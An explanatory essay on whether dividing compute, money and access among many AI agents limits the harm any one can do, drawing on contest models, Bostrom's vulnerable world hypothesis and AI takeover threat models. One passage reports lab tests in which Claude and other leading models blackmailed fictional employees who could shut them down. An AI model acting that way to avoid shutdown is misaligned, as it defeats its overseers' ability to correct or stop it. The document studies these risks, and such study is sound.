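# Fragmentation among AI agents and the harm any one agent can cause

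## What is being divided, and what would count as a limit?

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, fragmentation is the division of computing power, money and access among many separately controlled AI agents, so that no one agent holds much of the total. Some people think this would limit the damage any one agent could do. Others think it would not limit the worst acts, and might even add to the danger. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as what a small actor can now do with a computer or a laboratory. But much of it depends on two prior questions. The first is which things a division actually splits. The second is whether an agent's power to destroy depends on the absolute amount it has or on how much it has relative to everyone else.

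An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, and that has its own budget and permissions. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually build one by taking a general-purpose model, giving it tools such as a memory and a web browser, and adding software that lets it plan and act with little supervision. The general-purpose model starts as a base model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the network learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Many agents can be copies or adaptations of one base model.

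"Compute" means computing power, that is, chips and time on them. "Access" covers what an agent may use without owning it, such as an account with a model's developer, a password to a company's servers, or permission to order from a supplier.

### What runs out and what copies

If one agent uses an hour on a chip or spends a dollar, no other agent can use that hour or dollar. Splitting a fixed amount of compute or money among more agents therefore leaves each with less.

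Access depends on someone's permission. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells use of the model over the internet can refuse a customer or cut one off later. But giving access to one agent doesn't take it away from another, as giving out dollars does. If one agent gets the password to a server, every other agent's password still works. Access therefore stays divided only while the people who control it keep deciding not to give any one agent all of it.

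Knowledge and model weights can be copied without loss. A developer that publishes its weights still has them, and so does everyone who downloads them, so spreading them does not divide them. No one can recall the copies, either. Bostrom writes of discoveries in general, in the 2019 philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

Keeping weights secret slows copying but doesn't fully stop it, because of a technique Bengio and colleagues describe called distillation. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 on such a step. Distillation needs a teacher, so it can't advance the frontier, but it can copy abilities from models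 whose weights are secret.

Dividing compute while weights keep spreading has a rather lopsided effect, as some rough arithmetic shows. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million of these units. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was then using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, which implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million. If that total had been shared equally among a million agents, each would have had the equivalent of 12 to 17 H100s.

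Nobody could train a leading base model on fifteen chips. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for sixty days would occupy fifteen of them for about eleven hundred years. But fifteen chips could probably run a model that somebody else has trained. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI developer Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will also be able to run millions of copies of it. If a cluster of a million H100-equivalents could run even one million copies, then fifteen chips could run fifteen. Amodei's figure is a projection for about 2027, and the exact ratio is unreliable, but training takes so much more computing than running that even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. Dividing the chips would prevent their holders from training such a model long before it prevented them from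 running one.

### Reach, harm and the limit

An agent's destructive reach is the greatest harm it could cause alone with what it holds or can obtain. The definition includes what an agent can obtain because an inventory of what it owns could miss most of what it could be using next week. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use; they rent it from cloud companies. The word "alone" excludes pooling, in which agents combine their findings, budgets or access so that they act as one larger agent. A pool may reach much further than any of its members. Reach is a capacity, so an agent could be able to cause terrible harm and have no inclination to do so.

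Bostrom supplies a threshold for global harm: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With more than eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is over 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he was asking when a danger would be grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as much heavier surveillance, and a catastrophe can be that grave without killing everyone. An attack that killed a hundred million people would still fall far short of the threshold, so single agents could do appalling things even if none could do global harm.

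The limit in dispute is that no agent can cause global harm. Because this claim covers every agent, facts about the average agent can't establish it. If a million agents each hold a tiny share of the world's compute and one more holds a tenth of it, we can't infer from the small shares what the large agent could do.

The argument for fragmentation is that doing harm on a world scale takes a lot of equipment, skilled work and time, as well as the strength to overcome people and systems that resist. An agent with a thousandth of the world's resources has little of any of this, and it faces others that together hold the rest and mostly want the world to carry on. It might rob a bank or shut down a hospital, but the others would notice, repair the damage and stop it from going further. On this view, the division itself provides the protection, so not every agent has to be trustworthy.

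Some catastrophic acts may be cheap, or may become so. If a small laboratory and good instructions were enough to start a pandemic, an agent would need only enough money for the laboratory, and everyone else's wealth would matter only once the disease was spreading. Dividing resources would then leave many agents able to afford one, where a more concentrated world might have had a handful, and only one of them would need to act. The best-known general form of this worry is Bostrom's hypothesis that technology will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance change a great deal.

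### Share and amount

The two sides are often talking about different quantities. An agent's share, *s*, is its fraction of the total resources, *R*, and its absolute amount is *s* × *R*. Division lowers *s*. The claim that division limits harm assumes that an agent's reach depends on its share, as it would wherever the agent has to outspend or overpower the others. The opposing worry assumes that reach depends on the absolute amount, as it would wherever an act takes a fixed amount of resources and can succeed without beating anyone.

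If *R* were constant, the distinction between share and amount would matter less, because cutting an agent's share would cut its amount in the same proportion. But *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an agent whose share halves every year still ends each year with 65 per cent more compute than it began with. Under an equal division, the number of agents would have to grow 3.3-fold every year just to keep the amount per agent constant. Better models also let the same chips do more, which makes small amounts even harder to rely on as a limit.

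### A balance of power among AIs

Amodei considers a similar claim while discussing the danger that AI systems might turn against people. A possible objection is that many AI systems could keep one another in check through a balance of power, as humans do. Amodei gives two main replies.

One reply is that AI systems may fail together. Humans vary enormously, but AI systems "broadly share training and alignment techniques across the industry" (alignment is the effort to make a system's goals and conduct match what people intend). A flaw in one of these techniques may therefore appear in many systems at once, especially if most are built from a few base models. The other reply is that some technologies may favour attack over defence. Even if only a small fraction of AIs went wrong, they might use such technologies in ways the rest could not always block. Amodei adds that the balance of power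 among humans has not been perfectly reliable either, since some historical figures came close to taking over the world.

These replies address different parts of the objection. If agents share a failure, the others may not oppose one that goes wrong, and if attacks take few resources, their opposition may not be enough. A defender of fragmentation could accept both points and still argue that small holdings limit harm. A balance of power depends on others resisting, whereas a small holding is supposed to work even where nobody resists, because the agent lacks the resources to carry out the act. Shared failure does little to weaken this second protection unless the failing agents also pool what they have, but attacks that take few resources weaken it a great deal. Amodei's treatment is only a few sentences long and puts no numbers on either reply, so it is better read as a statement of the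 problem than as a refutation.

### How divided AI is in late 2026

AI is not very divided at the top, where the lead passes among very few companies. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

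Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, lag proprietary models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking each open model's score and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for the skills used to attack and defend computers. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably greater than any of these figures.

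A three-month lag is more reassuring if the harm an agent can cause depends on its share of total capability than if it depends on the absolute amount it has. Being three months behind could be a serious handicap against defenders who have the newest models. But if an act requires a fixed amount of capability, the lag only determines when the means become available to everybody.

Compute is more concentrated than models are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Use is somewhat less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute were together probably using under half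 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Computing capacity differs widely even among very large AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to put the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error (36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 1.1 million, so Horinger has roughly 7 per cent of its capacity. The companies that use a data centre's chips may not own them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at that site, and Anthropic and the software company Cursor among the users.

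Huawei's Horinger site is well behind the frontier, with about seven per cent of Colossus 2's compute, but it has about four-fifths of all the compute that OpenAI, then a leading company, was using at the end of 2023. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at 103,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by nearly three-quarters, to 141,000, by early 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million a year before that, so even if it then stopped growing, Horinger would still be only about eight per cent of its size.

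Fragmentation requires separate control, so a large number of agents is not enough to make a system fragmented. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for roughly ninety years. The run used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026). One company controlled all of those agents, so the run was not fragmented.

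## Why would a smaller share mean less power to destroy?

If the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had belonged to 10,000 separate owners, and one of them had tried to subdue the rest, it would have held a ten-thousandth of the resources and faced 9,999 equally strong opponents. Almost anyone would expect it to lose. The strongest argument for fragmentation starts from that expectation, and economists who study conflict have a formula that makes it precise enough to check.

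The formula is a contest success function, which gives an attacker's expected success from what attacker and defender each invest. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, sets out the usual version for two sides:

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

A and D are the resources the attacker and defender put in, and p is the attacker's chance of winning. The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. Evenly matched sides each have a 50 per cent chance, whatever m is. A side with twice its opponent's resources has a 67 per cent chance if m is 1, and 80 per cent if m is 2.

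*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes this as the standard form in the economics of conflict and interprets the exponent m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery, and as m grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort wins every time. The paper also gives a version with a multiplier on each side's term, for contests in which one side gets more out of each unit of effort. That version is more useful here because attacking may be easier than defending.

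### One attacker against all the others

Let N agents hold one unit of resources each. One attacks with its single unit, and the other N − 1 defend together with theirs. Let t be the attacker's multiplier divided by the defenders'. The formula becomes

chance = t / (t + (N − 1)^m)

When m is 1, t is simply the number of units of defence that one unit of attack offsets. (For other values of m, that number is the m-th root of t, so if m is 2, a t of 9 means that one unit offsets three.) Some illustrative values:

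| t | m | Chance with 10 agents | Chance with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 2 | 10% | 0.09% |

When t and m are both 1, an attacker's chance equals its share of the total. Among ten agents, raising m to 2 greatly helps the defenders, because nine of them then count as 81 against the attacker's 1. Raising t to 9 removes the protection, because one attacker then matches all nine defenders combined.

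None of these chances is zero, so the model shows that a small agent is unlikely to win but doesn't rule it out. The limit is absolute only when m is infinite. In that case, if t is 1, an agent with less than half of the total always loses.

The table also leaves out that division increases the number of attackers. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of turning on the others, and attackers act one at a time. Ten agents then produce a tenth of an attacker on average, and a hundred agents produce one. With t and m at 1, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 in both cases, because the tenfold drop in each attacker's chance of success cancels the tenfold rise in attackers. With t at 1 and m at 2, the expected number falls from about 0.0012 to 0.0001. But with t at 9 and m at 1, it rises from 0.05 to 0.083. Division can therefore make the whole system more dangerous even though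 weaker attackers lose more often. When attackers have any advantage, division makes the system safer only if m is above 1, meaning that superior resources count for more than their proportion. A high m helps only if the defenders are united. In Hirshleifer's version for a free-for-all, each of N equal players has a 1/N chance of winning whatever m is.

### Unequal shares and hiding places

The model assumes that agents have equal shares, that the others unite against an attacker, and that the attacker must defeat them to cause harm. The last assumption fails for any harmful act that doesn't require defeating others.

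The same formula works for unequal shares if the attacker's share of the total replaces its one unit and the rest of the total replaces the defenders' N − 1 units. Among agents that are equally good at attacking, the one with the largest share then has the highest chance of success. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. If a single agent had controlled all of that, and compute were the only thing that mattered, its chance of success would have been 10 to 15 per cent with t and m at 1, and 1 to 3 per cent with m at 2. Splitting the remaining compute among a billion agents rather than a thousand wouldn't lower that chance.

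In this formula, doubling everybody's resources changes nothing, and that is the precise sense in which share matters and amount doesn't. The property belongs to the ratio form, though, and Hirshleifer's main point is that the ratio form is only one of two natural choices. In the other, success depends on the difference between what the two sides put in:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − A)))

where k plays a role like that of m. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derives both forms from sets of axioms, so theory alone doesn't tell us which to use for a given conflict.

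The choice matters a good deal for fragmentation. In a world with 100 units of resources and k set at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in examples, one of ten equal agents has a 3.9 per cent chance of beating the other nine. One among a hundred has a 1.9 per cent chance against the rest, and one among a million still has 1.8 per cent. Beyond a hundred agents or so, further division barely lowers the attacker's chance, because its share is already close to zero and even a side with no resources has some chance of winning.

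Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to fit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. A contest among AI agents might easily fit the difference form. An agent that can copy itself to rented servers in several countries has places to hide, and its opponents may not know which agent attacked them. The first rounds of division would still help under either form, but the claim that ever finer division keeps adding safety depends on open-battlefield conditions.

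### The founders of OpenAI and Scott Alexander

People made this argument informally long before anyone applied contest functions to AI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman made it in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit whose work would be available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this might also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humans are already protected from such people because most humans are good and together they contain the rest, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared the alternative of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

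The steps match the model closely. Ability is widely shared, most of those who have it mean well, and those who mean well act together, so a lone bad actor loses.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes the interview and replies to it in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who would spend years testing a powerful AI before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who wouldn't test it. If Dr. Good publishes each advance, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it first, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is switched on.

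Carelessness would matter less if the other AIs could reliably stop whatever Dr. Amoral switched on, but Alexander gives two reasons to doubt that they could. The first is that AI might jump from feeble to superhuman within weeks or so, which is called a "hard takeoff". Even if everyone started with the same published code, whoever ran it first would then soon be far ahead, so equal access would not produce equal shares. The second is the control problem. Altman's argument assumes that people can direct the AIs they have, and if they can't, nobody can count on the many AIs to be defenders.

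Alexander also doubts that a monopolist is as frightening as OpenAI's founders thought. A government that noticed somebody becoming a quarter as powerful as itself would probably act, so a would-be ruler already faces an organised opponent with far more resources. This is the share argument again, but here it counts against the need to hand out AI.

Events so far support Altman's view of takeoff more than Alexander's. A few companies trade the lead, and open-weight models trail by months. This is closer to the gradual takeoff in which Alexander concedes that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. The worry about control has held up better. Amodei reports that in a laboratory test, Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down, and that leading models from the other major developers often did the same. The situations were contrived, but they illustrate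 the shared failures that Amodei warns of.

Within a month of announcing OpenAI, its founders had privately accepted that the case for spreading AI widely might not hold once AI became very powerful. In emails from the start of January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind, pointed Musk to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, granted the essay's central worry. If there is a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very rapidly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI later published his message along with Musk's reply, "Yup".

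### Good AI against bad AI

In a January 2024 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a version of this argument that depends on speed. He argued that publishing models lets everyone build on them, which makes progress as fast as possible, and that well-meaning people can use that progress to stay ahead while "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody did build a harmful AI, it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter, better-behaved AIs would take the harmful one down, much as police and armies deal with violent people.

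The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere and the police still function. Widespread guns haven't let any gunman take over the United States, but they kill a great many people, and LeCun went on to call them a much bigger danger to life in North America than AI. His example supports the idea that spreading power among many agents limits conquest, but gives very little support to the idea that it limits killing.

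Timing is also a problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who model conflict between advanced AIs, describe a contest that depends on time instead of resources. The first AI to become capable attacks a later one, and wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the defence takes 3, and the defender starts 60 days behind, the attacker almost certainly wins, even though the defence takes half as long to prepare. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the defender is ready on day 18 and the attack almost certainly fails.

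LeCun's argument works if the dangerous AI lags behind the others, since their lead gives them extra time to prepare, but it fails if the leading AI turns hostile. Openness could help in that case by shortening the other AIs' lag, but publishing a model also shortens the lag of the bad actors whom LeCun wants to keep behind.

LeCun accepts such risks because he considers the concentration of power in proprietary AI systems a bigger danger than everything else (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). His position had changed little by 2026. In a speech at the United Nations that year, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that people greatly overstate the danger of open models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and compared restricting access to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

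The speech also promotes Project Tapestry, in which countries, companies and universities would train one large model together. Each would keep its own data and computers, exchanging only the model's parameters, and could then adapt the result. This would spread control over AI well beyond a few American and Chinese companies. But it would also give many separately controlled agents the same base model, which creates the risk of shared failure that Amodei describes.

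### Copying the attacker's strategy

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a more careful version of the idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

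Christiano imagines that AI systems with goals opposed to ours control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. He then divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the hostile AI. Each group can do something equivalent to whatever that AI does to gain influence over the future. By symmetry, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99 per cent. The contest model gives the same answer when t and m are both 1. In effect, the strategy-stealing assumption is a reason for setting t at 1, because an attacker has no special advantage if the defenders can always copy what it does.

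Christiano lists ways in which the assumption could fail. People may be unable to build AI that competes effectively on their behalf. Human bodies are fragile, so a hostile AI could use weapons against people that wouldn't work against it. It might be more persuasive than humans, or cooperate more easily with other AIs than humans do with each other. It might also risk ruining everything when its opponents wouldn't.

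A critic discussing the assumption devised a small game that shows how powerful recklessness can be. Player A values winning at 3, a win for player B at 2, and mutual destruction at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A moves first and may surrender, pass, or press a button that has a 60 per cent chance of giving A victory and otherwise destroys both players. If A passes, B gets the same options, but B's button gives B the 60 per cent chance of victory. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

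B would press, because 60 per cent of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A knows this and expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. A had the same button and the first move, and could have done anything B might do, but gives in because only A minds mutual destruction.

I find no such possibility in a contest success function, which takes each side's effort as given and only works out who wins.

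 Someone who would rather lose than see everything destroyed can have most of the resources and still back down.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a slower version of the problem in a talk on whether good values can compete. He argues that even if people had solved alignment, "locust-like" value systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake might outcompete values such as preventing suffering. An agent that spends all its income on expansion will tend to gain share over one that spends part of its income on what it cares about. A small share would then limit the expanding agent only until its share grew.

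### The case for many agents

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give a reason to prefer many powerful AIs to one. Suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't share those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans may be able to join coalitions with others, as small states do. On this view, being sure of some allies is better than having a small chance that the only ruler is an ally.

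The main drawback they see is lasting conflict, in which humans could become civilian casualties of wars between AIs even if many of the AIs wished them well. On balance, they tentatively prefer many AIs. Their example doesn't require the allies to be a majority, so it is more modest than Altman's claim that the good would contain the bad. But it assumes that the 10 per cent is spread independently across AIs. If one training method determined all their values, having a thousand AIs would be no safer than having one.

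The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised technology, argues for deliberately building such a world. It says people have examined the dangers of many competing AIs far more closely than the dangers of putting one organisation in charge, which creates a single point of failure. One design it holds up as a model is seL4, the core of an operating system, in which each component can reach only the parts of the computer that it has explicit permission to use. An intruder who takes over one component gets only that component's permissions. Mathematical proofs back up this isolation, and vehicles running seL4 withstood attacks in a test by the American defence research agency DARPA.

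The software example shows that division can contain damage very well. But seL4 has designers who decide what each component may access, and a component can't rent more memory from outside the system or persuade another component to hand over a permission. AI agents in an open economy could do both. Foresight's other proposals, such as personal AIs that negotiate binding agreements among their owners, are partly meant to supply the cooperation that a world without a central designer would lack. Foresight says these ideas deserve more work and doesn't claim to have shown that a divided world would be safer.

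### Conquest and holding on

The share argument is strongest when the harm is ruling over others. An agent that wants to seize a government, conquer a country or control the world's computers has to overcome the people and agents who hold those things now, because taking control from them is its goal.

Keeping control is even harder than winning it, because the losers can try again. If a conqueror has a 90 per cent chance of putting down each year's resistance, its chance of lasting ten years is only about 35 per cent. Hirshleifer notes that a victor also has to find and extract the spoils, which takes resources even if nobody resists. A conqueror can improve its odds by using what it captures, so the others need to unite before it has taken much.

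However, attackers can do enormous harm even if they lose. Germany and Japan lost the Second World War to a larger coalition, but the war still killed roughly 3 per cent of the people then alive. That is well short of Bostrom's 15 per cent. A low chance of victory limits how long an aggressor rules more reliably than it limits how many people die.

Amodei's essay treats seizing power and causing destruction as separate risks, and fragmentation affects them differently. To illustrate the risk of seizing power, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million AIs, each more capable than a Nobel laureate, controlled by a dictator or a company. If a thousand independent owners split that country equally, each would have 50,000 geniuses, and an owner who wanted to rule the world would have to defeat the other 49.95 million.

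## When does an agent's share stop mattering?

An owner who only wanted to kill people, and didn't care who ruled afterwards, might not have to defeat anyone. If a few hundred geniuses could devise and carry out some method of killing a billion people, each of the thousand owners would have enough geniuses to do it. Bostrom (2019) considers whether technology will eventually make such methods possible, and what would follow if it did.

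### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Nuclear weapons are the main example of that luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

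In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the students it sent home would wonder why, and some would work it out. Nobody could round up all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, bombs destroy many cities and the survivors live under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

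The story is less far-fetched than it may sound, because the energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton blast would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The bomb was expensive because the energy was hard to release, and nobody in 1933 knew how hard that would be.

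### The hypothesis and its easiest case

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. "Devastation" means global harm, as defined earlier.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act. The world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly when nations think their vital interests are at stake. Actors' motives also vary widely. Many want money, power or convenience, and a few, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

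A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (Bostrom describes other types too, including one in which a great many ordinary actors each do slight damage.)

How easy a destructive technology has to be before it counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much harm each use does. Bostrom compares two tasks that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and the other produces a biological agent that can kill billions of people after one release. Bostrom thinks the nuclear case might not quite qualify, since most cities would probably escape. The biological case would, and civilization would probably fall within a few years.

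Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If they all found one another, they could form 1,600 teams of five. If every team then built its device, and every device killed 100,000 people, the first year's toll would be 160 million, or 2 per cent of humanity, which is far below 15 per cent. With the pathogen, one successful team would be enough to cause global harm.

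Bombs could also reach the threshold if they were bigger and easier to make. If one person working alone could build a hydrogen bomb that killed a million people, 1,200 builders would be enough, even if none of them knew the others existed. None would have done global harm alone, so the disputed limit could hold for every agent while unconnected agents together devastated the world.

### A threshold model

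The pathogen case is simpler, because one success is enough. Let the threshold cost, C, be the least an agent needs to carry out an act that does global harm, and let N agents split the world's total resources, R, equally. Each holds R/N. No agent can do global harm alone only if

R/N < C, which is the same as N > R/C

R/C is the number of such acts that the world's total resources could support. The limit holds only while there are more than R/C agents.

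In this example with 100 agents, total resources double and the threshold cost halves every year. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Year | Total resources (R) | Threshold cost (C) | Each agent holds | Limit needs more than | Agents able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20 agents | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 25 | 20 | 80 agents | 0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 12.5 | 40 | 320 agents | 100 |

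In year 0, each agent has a fifth of what it would need to act, so the limit holds comfortably. In year 1, each has four-fifths, and the limit holds narrowly. By year 2, each has more than three times what it needs, and all hundred can act. Every agent's share stays at 1 per cent throughout.

If only ten agents had split the same resources, each would have held 100 in year 0, and all ten could have done global harm from the start. Division into a hundred is clearly better than division into ten for the first two years, but worse in the third, because ten times as many agents can then do global harm.

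Dividing R among more agents would delay the change, but more agents would be able to act once it came. A thousand agents would hold 4 each in year 2, so the limit would still apply that year. In year 3, with R at 8,000 and C at 6.25, each would hold 8, and all thousand could act. The limit would last indefinitely only if the number of agents quadrupled every year.

An equal split is also the most favourable assumption for the limit, because it makes the largest holding as small as possible. An agent with 1.25 per cent of the total instead of 1 per cent could act in year 1. An agent with a tenth of the total could act in year 0, when it would hold 100 and need only 50. So a large enough N is necessary for the limit but doesn't guarantee it.

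The model is also crude in treating compute, money and access as one quantity, since an agent with plenty of money may find nobody willing to sell it what it needs. It assumes every agent needs the same amount to reach the threshold, though skill varies. With more realistic assumptions, agents would cross the threshold a few at a time instead of all at once.

But under most refinements, dividing resources among more agents would still shrink each agent's share without reducing C, the resources an agent needs to cause the harm. If somebody publishes an easier method, C falls for everyone who can read it, so one discovery can quickly undo the protection gained from many rounds of division.

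### How much worse are a hundred than one?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple model of the risk that actors who have the means to end civilization will use them. If E independent actors have the means, and each has a probability P of using them in any year, civilization's median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at only about two, representing the leaders of the United States and Russia. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) considers 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilization, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year. Civilization's median survival time is then 231 years, falling to 23 years with 30,000 such biologists.

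If each of the hundred agents in year 2 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting in a year, the median time until one does is about seven years. If a single agent held everything and had the same chance of acting, the median would be nearly seven hundred years. Dividing one holder into a hundred would reduce this danger only if it also made each agent more than a hundred times less likely to act. This comparison leaves out the other harms a single holder could do, above all ruling everyone else, and for those the argument from shares still counts in favour of division.

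How large E might become is very uncertain. Sotos searched a database of biomedical papers and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If a way to end civilization were discovered in that field, and each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, civilization's median survival time would be under four years. The 180,000 figure is a guess at how many people could use a method that nobody has found, and publishing five papers is a poor measure of that ability, but the estimate does show how fast E could rise from two.

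E also depends on defence. An actor counts only if the weapon would succeed once used, so a good enough vaccine could bring E back down. Bostrom similarly writes of vulnerabilities opening and closing. One opens when somebody discovers an easy method and closes when protection becomes affordable, if it ever does.

### Joy on knowledge, Amodei on motive

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He contrasted the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activities, and governments did most of this work. Companies develop the newer technologies because they have obvious commercial uses, and Joy expected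 that using them for harm would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He thought this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would be within reach of individuals and small groups.

Joy also pointed out that a bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a tiny robot that copies itself can keep spreading. This explains the difference between Bostrom's two teams. The nuclear team has to build another device for each explosion, while the biological team only has to make the first release, because the pathogen then multiplies in its victims' bodies. C can then be tiny compared with the harm, and the attacker's share of the world's resources barely affects the outcome.

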